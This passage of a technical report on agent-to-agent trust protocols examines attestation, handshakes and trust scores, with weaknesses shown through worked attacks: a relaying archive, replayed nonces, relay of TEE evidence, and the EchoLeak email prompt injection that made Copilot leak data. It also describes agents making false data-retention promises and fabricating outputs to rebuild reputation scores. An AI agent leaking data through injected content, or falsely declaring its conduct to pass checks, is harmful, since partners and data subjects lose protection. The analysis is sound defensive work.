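Suppose research.org promises to keep the interviews in the EU. If it rents its machine, the cloud company can sign a statement that the machine is in its Frankfurt region. Publisher.com can roughly test this by using another computer in Frankfurt to time the machine's reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the machine is at most about 1,000 km away. This rules out the US but not Switzerland or the UK.

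Neither check would reveal a backup in Virginia. To detect one, publisher.com needs a contract that gives it the right to send an auditor to inspect research.org's storage settings.

Keeping promises about purpose and onward use depends even more on people. Suppose research.org promises to use the interviews only for academic summaries and never to pass them on. A filter on the agent's outgoing traffic can block calls to unapproved services during the session. IAPP's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* recommends listing the data an agent may access and the services it may call, to help meet the purpose rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Such lists reduce the opportunities for misuse, but a summary for an insurer would need the same interviews and calls as one for a university, so the software can't detect which reader the summary is for.

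Publisher.com can try to catch some breaches itself. It could add an invented interview to the copy it sends research.org, then watch for details of that interview in other companies' products or in a model's answers. Finding any would be strong evidence that the data had spread. The data may still have spread if none appear, because models don't repeat everything they learn.

An honest operator can also break its promise by accident. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. A signed promise not to share data wouldn't have stopped that, so publisher.com should also ask for a filter on outgoing traffic, which might have.

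An auditor's findings would be more useful if agents could check them automatically. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for the toolkit that includes IATP, treats an agent's claims about itself as informational only and prefers statements from third parties, including auditors who vouch for an agent's compliance. But these statements are still unsigned, and Microsoft advises recipients not to treat them as proof. For now, an auditor could instead issue a signed verifiable credential with an expiry date and a list of what it inspected.

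### What happened when websites made similar promises

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardized in 2002, let websites make promises about data in a form that browsers could read. It had fields for purpose, recipients and retention, with retention values from `no-retention` to `indefinitely`. A site could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes summarizing how it used data linked to cookies.

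Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes and, by default, blocked cookies from third-party sites that sent no compact policy or an unsatisfactory one. Sites therefore had a reason to send codes that would pass, and the browser could not check the codes against what a site actually did.

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some sites mistyped a code, and others sent codes that contradicted each other. Thousands used the same invalid policy, which people had recommended as a way around the cookie blocking. That policy worked, and 98% of all the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked under the browser's default settings. Of the sites with errors, 134 held a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe.

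The researchers could detect only policies that were invalid on their face. A site that sent valid codes and then ignored them would have passed, so the study doesn't show how many policies were false.

Agents create much the same incentive. If publisher.com releases data only to agents that declare `none`, research.org's developers have a reason to declare it whether or not it is true. They might also make a promise without noticing, because IATP's quick-start code already sets retention to `EPHEMERAL`, and a developer who pastes it in publishes that commitment.

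Some of P3P's problems are easier to fix between agents. Internet Explorer let unrecognized codes through, but ATN has a short list of permitted values for `persistence`, and publisher.com can reject anything else. This would catch typing errors and invalid values but not false promises. Leon and colleagues concluded that web users couldn't rely on P3P policies unless regulators took action against companies that published erroneous ones. Publisher.com is better placed than those users because it can insist on a contract, keep research.org's signed promise, and stop sending data if it discovers a breach.

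The largest difference from P3P is TEE evidence, which Research.org can now use to support a claim that its program stores nothing, at least inside the TEE. But a promise to use the interviews only for academic research is still about as hard to check as a P3P purpose code was.

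## Exchanging and checking the statements

Research.org and publisher.com each have an identity, a manifest, a chain of grants and some evidence about what they run. An attacker can copy most of these documents, so receiving them proves little. Publisher.com must also check that the documents are current and that they describe the machine at the other end of the connection.

### The ATN handshake, message by message

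To look up the dataset agent, the research agent first fetches publisher.com's signed list of agents from a fixed address, `https://publisher.com/.well-known/atn`, and checks the signature against an authority it already accepts. It then downloads the dataset agent's manifest, delegation chain and provenance document. If a signature fails or a document has expired, the research agent can stop there, having revealed little more than its network address.

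The handshake in Somoza's draft has four messages. The sender signs each one as a JWS and sends it over HTTPS.

1. `ATH_HELLO`, from the research agent. It contains the agent's name, the addresses and hashes of its three documents, and the protocol versions it supports. It asks for `data-read` for 600 seconds and adds the time and a nonce, `n-init-001`. Publisher.com checks the signature, downloads the documents, compares their hashes with those in the message and verifies each document. It must reject any that is expired, altered or wrongly signed. If the two agents share no protocol version, publisher.com replies with `ATH_REJECT` and the exchange ends.
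2. `ATH_OFFER`, from publisher.com. It contains the terms that publisher.com has worked out from the two manifests, references to its own three documents, a new nonce, `n-resp-001`, and a copy of the research agent's nonce. The research agent should stop if the signature is wrong or the copied nonce isn't the one it sent.
3. `ATH_ACCEPT`, from the research agent. It repeats the terms and publisher.com's nonce. Publisher.com should stop if either differs from what it sent. A research agent that wants other terms can send `ATH_COUNTER` instead, at most twice.
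4. `ATH_RECEIPT`, from publisher.com. It contains a session number, both agents' names, the terms, the hashes of all six documents and an expiry time. The research agent checks it and adds its own signature.

The exchange must finish within 30 seconds and four round trips.

Neither the HELLO nor the ACCEPT message has a field for the intended recipient, and a dishonest third party could exploit this. Suppose the research agent contacts an archive that secretly wants publisher.com's data. The archive forwards the HELLO to publisher.com, copies publisher.com's terms and nonce into its own offer, and forwards the research agent's acceptance to publisher.com. Publisher.com then holds a genuine acceptance from research.org, although research.org sent it in response to the archive's offer. The archive could then request data in research.org's name, unless publisher.com requires proof of identity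 with every request.

Waiting for the second signature on the receipt would expose the trick, because the research agent has no reason to sign a receipt that names publisher.com. But the draft defines no message for returning that signature. Builders should add such a message, and name the recipient in every message.

The draft's "mutual mode", for cases where both sides are sensitive, also needs correcting. It requires each agent to present all four ATN documents in the first two messages, but the fourth is the receipt, which doesn't exist at that point.

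### InterSAGE's challenge and response

InterSAGE has a shorter exchange, which checks identity and permissions but does not take a new measurement of the software. A component called the kernel holds each agent's private key. Zou and colleagues describe the exchange as follows.

1. The research agent's kernel checks both agents' identity cards with the registry.
2. It creates a 32-byte nonce, n_A, that is valid for 60 seconds. It signs the nonce and sends it with the signature, σ_A.
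3. Publisher.com's kernel checks σ_A, creates and signs its own nonce, n_B, and returns it with the signature, σ_B.
4. The research agent's kernel checks σ_B.
5. The kernels issue session tokens that contain the permitted scope and a shared secret, k = H(n_A ‖ σ_A ‖ n_B ‖ σ_B).

In the protocol as written, each kernel signs only the nonce it chose itself. Someone who recorded publisher.com's nonce and signature from a session with another customer last week could send them to research.org today, and the signature would still verify. Because research.org has never seen that nonce and can't tell how old a random number is, the single-use and expiry rules that Zou and colleagues say make replay impossible would not stop this. If each kernel signed both nonces and both names, the old signature would fail.

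The shared secret k has a similar flaw. Every value used to compute it crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can compute it too unless the exchange runs inside an encrypted connection.

The two kernels can exchange statements directly and each check the registry, or a Trusted Attestation Service can pass the messages between them, cache the results of earlier registry checks and issue the session tokens, much as a single sign-on service does for people. Either way, the agents' kernels keep the private keys. Using the service saves time but reveals to it which agents are dealing with each other, and an intruder who controlled it could issue tokens for sessions that neither agent requested. Zou and colleagues suggest the service for clusters of agents within an organization and direct exchange for open contact between organizations. Direct exchange therefore suits research.org and publisher.com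 better, though both still have to accept the same registry.

Formal proofs can catch mistakes of this kind. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that runs agent sessions over mutually authenticated TLS, and proves that it enforces rules on who may contact whom and how many messages each agent may send. The proof does not cover time limits, which depend on a trusted clock, and it assumes a shared provider that follows the protocol.

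### Replay and downgrade

ATN uses nonces and timestamps to defend against replay. An agent must reject a message if it has already seen the nonce in that session, or if the timestamp differs too much from its own clock. Somoza recommends a limit of 60 seconds.

If an attacker resends a recorded ACCEPT, publisher.com can reject it by checking the returned nonce, because the old message contains the wrong one. A recorded HELLO is more useful to an attacker because it opens a new session, so checking a list of nonces from the old session won't detect it. The attacker can't sign the next message, but still receives publisher.com's offer and makes publisher.com verify three documents. Publisher.com can prevent this by keeping one list of nonces for all sessions. With a 60-second limit in each direction, it must store each nonce for about two minutes.

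In *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), the receiving system issues a random challenge that works once and expires after 30 seconds by the receiver's clock, so the two systems' clocks don't need to agree. The agent signs the challenge together with the method, path and body hash of its request, so a thief can't attach the signature to a different request. This gives stronger protection than ATN's timestamps, but every request needs its own challenge. Fernandez calls the protocol stateless, although the receiver has to track outstanding challenges.

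In a downgrade attack, someone on the network makes two agents use an older, weaker version of a protocol than they both support. Only `ath1` exists so far, but suppose the research agent also offers an `ath2`, and an attacker deletes it from the HELLO. Publisher.com must copy the list it received into its signed offer, so the research agent can see that an entry is missing and stop. This is a second check, because the signature on the HELLO should already have exposed the change.

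The copied list covers protocol versions but not signature algorithms, which ATN agents don't negotiate separately. Publisher.com therefore needs its own list of acceptable algorithms. Otherwise, a forger could choose the weakest one that Publisher.com's software still supports.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Relay attacks defeat both nonces and clocks. Suppose research.org has two machines. Machine A runs the approved program in a TEE, and machine B runs an altered program that keeps a copy of everything. Publisher.com connects to B and sends a fresh nonce. B passes the nonce to A, receives a report and hands it to publisher.com. The report is recent, correct and signed by a real processor, but it describes A, and publisher.com is about to send patient interviews to B.

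*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this danger and proposed a remedy, RA-TLS, which puts the evidence and a link to the TLS key in the certificate. The protection depends on what the processor's report contains.

| What the report is tied to | What an attacker needs to relay it |
|---|---|
| A nonce | Access to any machine that runs the approved program |
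| The public key used for TLS | The matching private key as well |
| A value computed from the connection's own secrets | Control of the program or hardware at the attested end |

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing this problem. Its announced charter requires support for fresh evidence on each connection and forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation. Two competing drafts were active in July 2026. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2026) puts the evidence inside the TLS handshake and allows both sides to supply it. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which Sheffer also co-authored, sends it immediately after the handshake.

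With evidence sent after the handshake, publisher.com could check the research agent like this.

1. The two agents complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. Publisher.com asks for evidence and sends a fresh nonce.
3. The research agent's TLS software uses a standard function, the TLS exporter, to compute a 32-byte value from the nonce and the connection's secrets. Only the two ends of the connection can compute this value.
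4. The processor signs a report containing Hash(public_key ‖ exported_value), where the public key is the one in the agent's certificate.
5. Publisher.com computes the same hash from its own end and compares the two.

If machine B tries to relay a report from machine A, the comparison fails because A's exported value comes from its connection with B, and that connection has different secrets from B's connection with publisher.com. For mutual attestation, the agents repeat the steps in the other direction.

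The draft also prohibits session resumption, a TLS shortcut for reconnecting, because an application might otherwise start sending data before the new check finishes. The TLS software also has to run inside the TEE. If research.org's connections end at an ordinary load balancer, the load balancer holds the secrets, and a report about the agent doesn't show where the data goes next.

Two other designs work with less cooperation from the TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the report to Y, a one-time public value that a server sends in each full handshake, by including

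b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

where the group specifies the mathematical setting for the key exchange. Y is public, so an observer program inside the protected virtual machine can read it without any change to the TLS library. An attacker who copies Y can't derive the connection's keys without the secret number behind it. The observer does have to establish that Y came from a connection on its own machine.

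*PRA-TLS* (2026) deals with client programs such as the research agent, where one component receives the request and another produces the evidence. If both components are on the same machine, they can derive the same secret key from its TEE. One component encrypts the nonce with this key and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has passed the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

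### What the formal analyses found

Researchers have checked several of these protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura examined RA-TLS and an earlier IETF draft in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026). Both protocols send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, and the researchers found that an attacker could divert a client to a different server. In the example, publisher.com would know it had reached a machine running the approved summarizer, but that machine might belong to a stranger who had installed the same open-source program. To rule this out, publisher.com needs to check the owner's certificate as well as the evidence.

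Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, then tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of the two. They found all seven insecure against relay attacks. An important assumption in their model is that the private key the protected program generated for TLS can leak to the attacker.

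People disagree about how realistic that is. Sakurai argues that such a leak requires a physical attack on the hardware, if the evidence covers the certificate and not just a nonce. On that view, proof that a trustworthy organization owns the machine is enough protection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that attackers can also work out a key if the software generated it badly, for example after someone copied a virtual machine along with the state of its random number generator. They cite a flaw that made some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though they don't show that it broke any attested connection.

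Vendors seem to take the problem seriously. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys published security advisories in 2026, and Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. The earlier IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. The problem is narrower than the list of 14 published entries suggests, since seven concern Privasys products and three describe the same Cocos AI flaw. Sardar also leads the competing draft and so has a stake in the result.

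Attestation after the handshake is still the better choice for agents. An agent may load its context after it connects, and Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, points out that evidence from the handshake can't cover that context. Publisher.com can also ask for new evidence later on the same connection. But the relay analysis covered only a server proving itself to a client, so it doesn't prove that the mutual version is secure.

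### ATN's provenance document and the session

ATN's provenance document has no field for the other agent's nonce or for anything that belongs to a TLS connection, and Somoza's sample is valid for twelve hours. Research.org could therefore measure an approved machine at 8 a.m. and present the result from an altered machine that evening, without a live relay.

The signed HELLO includes the document's hash, so publisher.com can confirm that the holder of the agent's key presented this document. It can't confirm that the key is inside the machine the document describes. Somoza acknowledges that the document can't show what the agent is running now, and recommends short validity periods and regular renewal, which limit the age of the evidence but don't tie it to the session.

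Adding a nonce field wouldn't be enough, because the messages come in the wrong order. The research agent commits to its document in the HELLO and receives publisher.com's nonce only in the offer. The draft also tells agents to reject a document whose hash differs from the one in the organization's published list, which would rule out a new document for each session. (The sample list contains no such hashes.)

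A builder can fix this in two ways. First, the research agent can generate its signing key inside the TEE and include the key's hash in the evidence. Its signature on the ACCEPT, which contains publisher.com's fresh nonce, then shows that the measured program took part. This works through proxies, but publisher.com must also encrypt the data to a key named in the evidence, or the data could still end up on another machine. Alternatively, the builder can run the TLS check on the same connection before the HELLO and treat the provenance document as background information. This is simpler if no proxy terminates the TLS connection.

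### Who discloses first

A posture report can help an attacker because it may name the agent's model, software build and processor firmware. The attacker can then look up known flaws in each or practise attacks on a copy of the model. Each organization would therefore prefer to see the other's report before sending its own.

With ATN's default way of finding agents, the answering agent discloses its documents first. Anyone who requests the dataset agent's address receives its manifest, delegation chain and provenance document, or links to them. Somoza allows the agent that opens the exchange to present only the documents its request requires. The other agent may ask for more, and if the first declines, the handshake ends. But the draft has no message for asking, and mutual mode, the obvious choice between two organizations, requires all the documents at once.

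In *Automated Trust Negotiation* (2000), Winsborough, Seamons and Jones addressed this problem by having each party attach a condition to each sensitive credential, stating what the other must show before receiving it. For example, research.org might show its university membership to anyone, but its ethics approval only to a certified archive. Publisher.com shows its archive certificate, research.org responds with the approval, and publisher.com then releases the terms for the interviews.

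The paper compares two strategies. In the eager one, each party sends every credential whose condition the other has met. This is quick but reveals credentials that the transaction didn't need. In the parsimonious one, the parties exchange requests to find a workable order for sending credentials before they send any. That protects the credentials better, but the requests reveal what each party cares about. Neither strategy helps if each side refuses to send a certain kind of document until the other has sent the same kind.

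ATN limits the negotiation to four round trips, which is probably enough for research.org and publisher.com. They could exchange certificates first, then manifests and grants, and then a result from an independent verifier. If the data is confidential enough to require the details, research.org can send the raw evidence to a verifier both sides trust instead of to publisher.com. The verifier can then report whether the processor and firmware are on publisher.com's accepted list.

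### Two programs that each contain the other's hash

Suppose both organizations run published programs in TEEs, and each wants its program to refuse any partner except the one it has reviewed. If each developer writes the partner's expected hash into the code, neither can finish without first having the other's hash. The hash of research.org's program depends on its code, which contains publisher.com's hash, which in turn depends on code that contains research.org's hash.

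Chen and Zhang's *MAGE* (2022) solves this for Intel's SGX by having developers use a property of SHA-256. The hash function processes its input in order, one block at a time, so someone can stop partway, write down the intermediate state, and let another person continue from there.

1. Each developer finishes a program except for a reserved area at the end, and records the intermediate state, h, at that point.
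2. The developers put all the states into one list, T, and copy T into the reserved area of every program.
3. Each program works out a partner's final measurement by starting from the partner's state and continuing through T.

For program i, the measurement is

M_i = Continue(h_i, T), where T = (h_1, …, h_n)

None of the intermediate states depends on T, so the circle is broken.

The method suits a fixed group of programs whose developers release them together. When research.org fixes a bug, its state changes, which changes T, so publisher.com has to rebuild its program and have it reviewed again. Two organizations with separate release schedules would do better to build the public key of a reviewer they both trust into their programs. Each program then accepts any partner whose hash the reviewer has signed. However, anyone who steals the reviewer's private key can approve a malicious program.

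### How long the exchange takes

Somoza's latency budget, which is estimated rather than measured, allows 500 to 1,500 milliseconds for a first contact and 150 to 300 for a repeat, when the agents already have a connection open and copies of each other's documents.

| Step | First contact | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Open a TLS connection | 100–200 ms | 0 |
| Fetch the list of agents | 20–50 ms | 0 |
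| Fetch three documents | 50–100 ms | 0 |
| Verify signatures | 1–2 ms | 1–2 ms |
| Validate provenance | 1–5 ms | 1 ms |
| Exchange the four messages | 150–300 ms | 150–300 ms |
| Sign the receipt | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Somoza's total | 500–1,500 ms | 150–300 ms |

The first-contact steps add up to only about 320 to 660 milliseconds, and the draft doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference may be because the table counts only one side's downloads. Publisher.com also has to connect to research.org and fetch its list and documents before it can make an offer. At the same rates, that adds 170 to 350 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 490 to 1,010 milliseconds.

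The 1 to 5 milliseconds for provenance is realistic only if publisher.com checks a signature on a document that already exists. Fresh evidence takes much longer. In a preliminary test that Sardar reports, Markus Rudy measured attested TLS in Edgeless Systems' Contrast software over a local connection. Setting up the connection and producing evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel's TDX. Checking the Intel evidence took another 340 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for remote services, so keeping local copies of the manufacturer's data could shorten the check.

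If both organizations used Intel machines and checked each other in turn, fresh evidence would take about 2.7 seconds in total. That is well within ATN's 30-second limit, though Omega's 26 seconds of measurements would nearly use it up.

The handshake delays the agents once per session, and Somoza's time budget adds nothing to later requests. A three-second start makes little difference to a research agent that reads hundreds of interviews. For a single lookup in a public dataset, the handshake could easily take longer than the lookup itself, and an ordinary TLS connection with a signed request would be enough.

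## Deciding whether to proceed and on what terms

Once the signatures and hashes have been verified, publisher.com has to work out which permissions apply to this session and decide whether research.org has proved enough to receive them. No standard covers this step. The IETF draft *Agent Session Requirements* (August 2026) only sets out requirements for how agents might open sessions and negotiate capabilities, but Somoza's ATN draft already has rules detailed enough to work through by hand.

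### Combining two permissions

The research agent's opening message contains only permission names, such as `data-read`, so publisher.com looks up the details in the agent's manifest. Somoza's rules keep a permission only if both manifests list it with the same name and the same address and hash for its formal definition, and neither side refuses it. Publisher.com then combines the two entries field by field.

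The first seven rows below come from Somoza's worked example. The last six fill in fields that the example omits, with invented values.

| Field | Requested | Offered | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `actions` | read, list, search | read, list | Keep shared items | read, list |
| `resources` | `dataset:public/*`, `dataset:internal/*` | `dataset:public/*` | Keep the overlap | `dataset:public/*` |
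| `rate_limit` | 1,000 a minute | 500 a minute | Lower number | 500 a minute |
| `data_residency` | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | Keep shared items | US, EU |
| `effects` | `read_only` | `read_only` | Lower impact | `read_only` |
| `external_calls` | `listed_only` | `forbidden` | Stricter mode | `forbidden` |
| `max_cost_usd` | 1.00 | 0.50 | Lower number | 0.50 |
| `time_window` | 9:00–17:00 | 12:00–20:00 | Keep the overlap | 12:00–17:00 |
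| `sub_invocations` | `fresh_handshake_required` | `forbidden` | Stricter mode | `forbidden` |
| `persistence` | `session_only` | `none` | Stricter mode | `none` |
| `max_tokens` | 100,000 | 50,000 | Lower number | 50,000 |
| `max_duration_seconds` | 1,800 | 600 | Lower number | 600 |
| `preconditions` | A person approves | TLS 1.3 | Keep all | Both apply |

If the two sides share no actions, datasets, regions or hours, the whole permission disappears.

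Suppose publisher.com corrects a typo in its definition of `data-read`. The hashes no longer match, so the research agent gets no permission, even though every row above still overlaps. The same happens if research.org's lawyers add `data-read` to its list of refusals and nobody deletes the old permission entry. The refusal overrides that entry, since Somoza calls refusals absolute. The draft doesn't specify what publisher.com should send back when no permission remains.

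The same manifests should always produce the same result, so the research agent can do the calculation too. It should stop if publisher.com's offer is wider than its own result. A narrower offer may reflect publisher.com's policy for strangers.

Somoza's prototype ran the calculation between two synthetic agents, and the result matched the rules. That doesn't show that two developers would read the rules the same way, and several of them are easy to read differently:

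- Rate limits are text, such as `1000/min`. If the other entry is `20/sec`, the smaller number is 20, but the lower limit is 1,000 a minute, because 20 a second is 1,200 a minute.
- A refusal can have a scope, such as writing to external systems, but the matching rule mentions only its category or the permission's name. Software that follows the rule literally would block internal writes as well.
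- The precondition `counterparty_provenance` requires a document from "the other side". After merging the two lists, software can't tell which side that is unless it also records who set the condition.
- `fresh_handshake_required` ranks as stricter than `same_scope`, but the draft has no rule that keeps a fresh handshake within the current session's terms. A subagent could come away with more than its parent has.

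### Willingness and access

This method assumes that both entries describe the same thing, as they do for the rate limit. Research.org will send at most 1,000 requests a minute and publisher.com will answer at most 500, so both can accept a limit of 500.

With retention, however, publisher.com might declare `none` only because its own agent forgets each request, and not mind if research.org keeps the data until the session ends. The calculation still forbids research.org from keeping it. If publisher.com instead declares `durable` because it keeps request logs, and research.org declares `session_only`, the result appears to require publisher.com to discard its logs.

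Using the cost field for prices would cause a worse problem. Suppose publisher.com charges 50 cents and research.org will pay at most 30. Taking the lower number would set the price at 30 cents, which publisher.com never agreed to accept. Somoza defines the field as a ceiling, so a price needs its own field and a rule that the budget must be at least as high as the price.

Somoza treats the two entries alike because ATN is meant for peers. In OAuth, a client asks a resource server for access, but Somoza argues that agents working together have no resource server. Yet in the draft's main example, one agent has datasets and the other requests access to them. Somoza accepts that OAuth-style access suits a passive resource, and publisher.com's agent is close to one if it only serves files.

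A builder could handle access and duties separately. The research agent would get only the access that it requests and that both its chain of grants and publisher.com's policy for this caller allow. The terms would name the party responsible for each duty, such as deleting the data within a day. That party could accept or decline the duty, and declining would end the negotiation.

### When a narrower scope is riskier

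The calculation never gives the research agent an action that either side left out, but allowing fewer actions can expose more data. In the worked example, the agent loses `search`, which would have returned only the ten interviews it needs about one illness. It may now have to list the whole collection and read every interview to find them.

Losing one permission can also make another more dangerous. Somoza's proposed registry includes `payment-init`, for starting a payment, and `human-relay`, for passing a request to a human approver. Suppose both agents list both permissions, but their hashes for `human-relay` differ. The session then keeps `payment-init` but loses `human-relay`, the route to the approver. A precondition requiring human approval would prevent this, but someone has to remember to add it. The draft has no way to specify that two permissions must be kept or dropped together.

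Spending and time limits can also cause harm, because exceeding one ends the session. An agent doing a reading task ends up with half a summary. An agent making a booking might pay for the flight and run out of budget before reserving the seat.

The scope can also be too wide for the task. The opening message has fields for permission names, duration and purpose, but not for a shorter list of datasets. If research.org's manifest covers ten collections because different tasks need them, a task that needs one collection still gets all of the ten that publisher.com allows. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* suggests a better starting point by defining an agent as a single run of a single task, with one ceiling on capabilities for all the work in that run. ATN could similarly let the opening message include a complete, narrower permission entry.

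### Required checks and trust scores

Publisher.com also has to decide whether research.org's evidence is good enough. It can require research.org to pass each check, or it can combine the results into a score.

Microsoft's AgentMesh, from the same toolkit as IATP, does both. Its handshake runs eight checks in order, and any failure ends it. They include whether the challenge has expired, whether the caller is in the registry and whether the signature matches the registered key. One check compares the caller's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1,000, with a threshold of 700 by default. The software takes the score from the registry, not from the caller. The formula is

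score = 0.25P + 0.25S + 0.20Q + 0.15R + 0.15C

where P is policy compliance, S is security posture, Q is output quality, R is efficient use of resources, and C is how well the agent works with others. An agent with a security posture of 0 and 1,000 for everything else scores 750 and passes.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* uses different components and weights but has the same weakness. Identity counts for 15% of the score, and an agent with expired credentials, no registered identifier and an unverified sponsor still gets 400 out of 1,000 for it. If the agent's conduct is perfect, its total is 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × 400 = 910. That puts it in the top tier, "Verified Partner", and is enough to delegate work across organizations even under the strictest suggested settings. The handshake would still reject an unregistered agent, but only because it checks registration separately.

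*ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft, scores agents on five components, each worth 20% by default. One, code attestation, records whether anyone has verified the agent's code or configuration against its declared specification. An agent with 0 for code attestation and 100 for the rest scores 80, enough for the top level, where it can make payments of up to $50,000 each. Operators can change the weights, but no component may count for more than 40%, so they cannot make code attestation compulsory. Even at 40%, the same agent would score 60 and could make payments of up to $1,000.

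Sharif's draft limits how quickly an agent can reach the top level by requiring at least 90 days at the level below, 500 successful actions, no anomalies and a person's approval. It also has separate gates for matters such as sanctions, and a denial at any gate blocks the action. An operator who needs proof of the agent's code should require it at a gate.

A score also works badly for new agents. AgentMesh gives a newly registered agent 500 points, so the research agent would fall below the default threshold of 700 no matter how good its evidence was.

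### How IATP scores an agent

IATP calculates the first of its two scores from the agent's manifest, and a policy then blocks the request, issues a warning or allows it. The attributes that Agent OS lists include whether the agent's actions are reversible, its privacy contract and its service-level commitments, all of which are promises. Agent OS's description of the package gives no point values, so the example below uses invented ones and adds proof of the running code as a fourth component. In the example, a total of 6 or more means "allow", and anything lower produces a warning.

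| Component | Maximum | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to reverse actions on request | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Promises to keep no data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Promises a level of service | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Proves which code it runs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Agent A is admitted without proving anything, since its operator could have obtained all seven points by editing a text file. Agent B, which has proved what code it runs and disclosed that it keeps data for 30 days, gets the warning. If publisher.com required proof of the code, Agent A would fail, and publisher.com could decide separately whether it can accept Agent B's 30-day data retention.

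IATP rightly checks a signed code hash separately from the score. But Agent OS's quick-start example launches an agent without this attestation, so publisher.com would have to make the check compulsory.

The second score is a reputation from 0 to 10. According to *Implementation Summary*, a file in the project's repository, an agent counts as trusted from 6 and as a verified partner from 8. A critical hallucination, the worst offence, lowers the score by 2 points, and each successful response raises it by 0.1. An agent answering 300 requests a minute can therefore make up for a critical hallucination in four seconds, with 20 successful responses. A response counts as successful if its web status code is in the 200s, even if the agent fabricated the data in it. Microsoft's guide limits gains to 50 points a day on its 1,000-point scale, and IATP needs a similar limit.

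When IATP servers share reputations, they keep the lower of two scores for the same agent. This stops a friendly server from inflating an agent's score, but a hostile server could lower a competitor's score.

### When a score makes sense

Adding scores together makes sense when a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another. For example, a long record of punctual delivery might make up for slower responses, but no record of punctuality makes up for an unknown program receiving patient interviews.

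*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) distinguishes several bases for trust between agents, including claims, proofs, financial stakes, reputation and constraints. A single combined score doesn't show which of these an agent relied on. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) preserves more of that information by separating the level of identity verification from the behavior score. *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026) reports several scores instead of one, so publisher.com could set a minimum for each.

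IETF's *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (2026) instead multiplies scores for an agent's connections, the integrity of its records and the variety of its past partners, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. An agent with one low score can still pass. If the pass mark is 0.25, for example, scores of 0.3, 1 and 1 are enough.

Required checks can also turn away honest callers. If each of eight checks wrongly fails 1% of honest callers, independently of the others, together they turn away about 8%. A verifier with an out-of-date list of firmware versions could reject every partner that had just installed a security update. Publisher.com should therefore require only the checks whose failure would lead it to withhold the data. Once a caller passes those, Publisher.com can use a score to set the rate limit or decide how closely to watch the session.

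### Partners that can prove only part

Many organizations won't be able to supply every document. ATN has a one-sided mode for cases such as a public service, in which "only the trusted side must present full artifacts". Somoza doesn't define the trusted side, but the sensible choice is whichever side could do harm by being dishonest. For public datasets, research.org mainly needs to know that the data is genuine, so publisher.com should supply the documents. For the confidential interviews, research.org should supply the documents, and if its questions are also confidential, both sides should.

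Publisher.com also needs separate permission entries for the two cases. Somoza's sample `data-read` entry requires the other side's provenance document, so a caller using one-sided mode to avoid sending one would fail that precondition.

In Mih's (2026) draft, *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, the requesting organization signs each request and the performing organization signs a record of what it did. Mih expects partners' abilities to differ "for years". If the requester can't sign, the performer may go ahead under its own policy, but it must mark the record as having reduced assurance so nobody can later mistake it for one that both sides signed. The marker doesn't make the transaction safer, so publisher.com still needs a rule for when to accept reduced assurance.

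Mih also has the performer record each check as passed, failed or not evaluated, and give a reason if it was not evaluated. Code that stores only true or false can easily record a pass when the verifier was offline. Sharif's default is to deny access whenever the software can't evaluate trust. That is right for the interviews, but for a public dataset publisher.com could proceed and note in the record that trust wasn't evaluated.

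A document may also be withheld deliberately. Someone who has altered research.org's program has a good reason to report that the TEE is unavailable. For confidential data, publisher.com should treat missing evidence like evidence that fails verification. It should also keep a record of which partners have supplied evidence before and treat it as a warning sign if one stops.

Publisher.com can offer less data to a partner that proves less. A policy might look like this, with each row adding to the one above:

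| Research.org shows | Publisher.com releases |
|---|---|
| Its identity | Titles of public datasets |
| A valid chain of grants | The public datasets |
| An independent verifier's result | Unpublished datasets with no personal data |
| Fresh TEE evidence tied to the connection, and a contract | The patient interviews |

The rows differ in what data the agent gets rather than the request rate. Cutting the rate from 500 requests a minute to ten wouldn't protect the interviews, because leaking even one would be a serious breach.

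If nothing on the list is acceptable, publisher.com should refuse. Mih treats a refusal as a completed exchange, in which publisher.com signs a record of the checks behind its decision and research.org acknowledges receiving it. The reasons for a refusal can help an honest partner replace an expired document, but they can also help an attacker adjust the next attempt, so a stranger should perhaps get only a general reason.

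### Keeping the decision outside the language model

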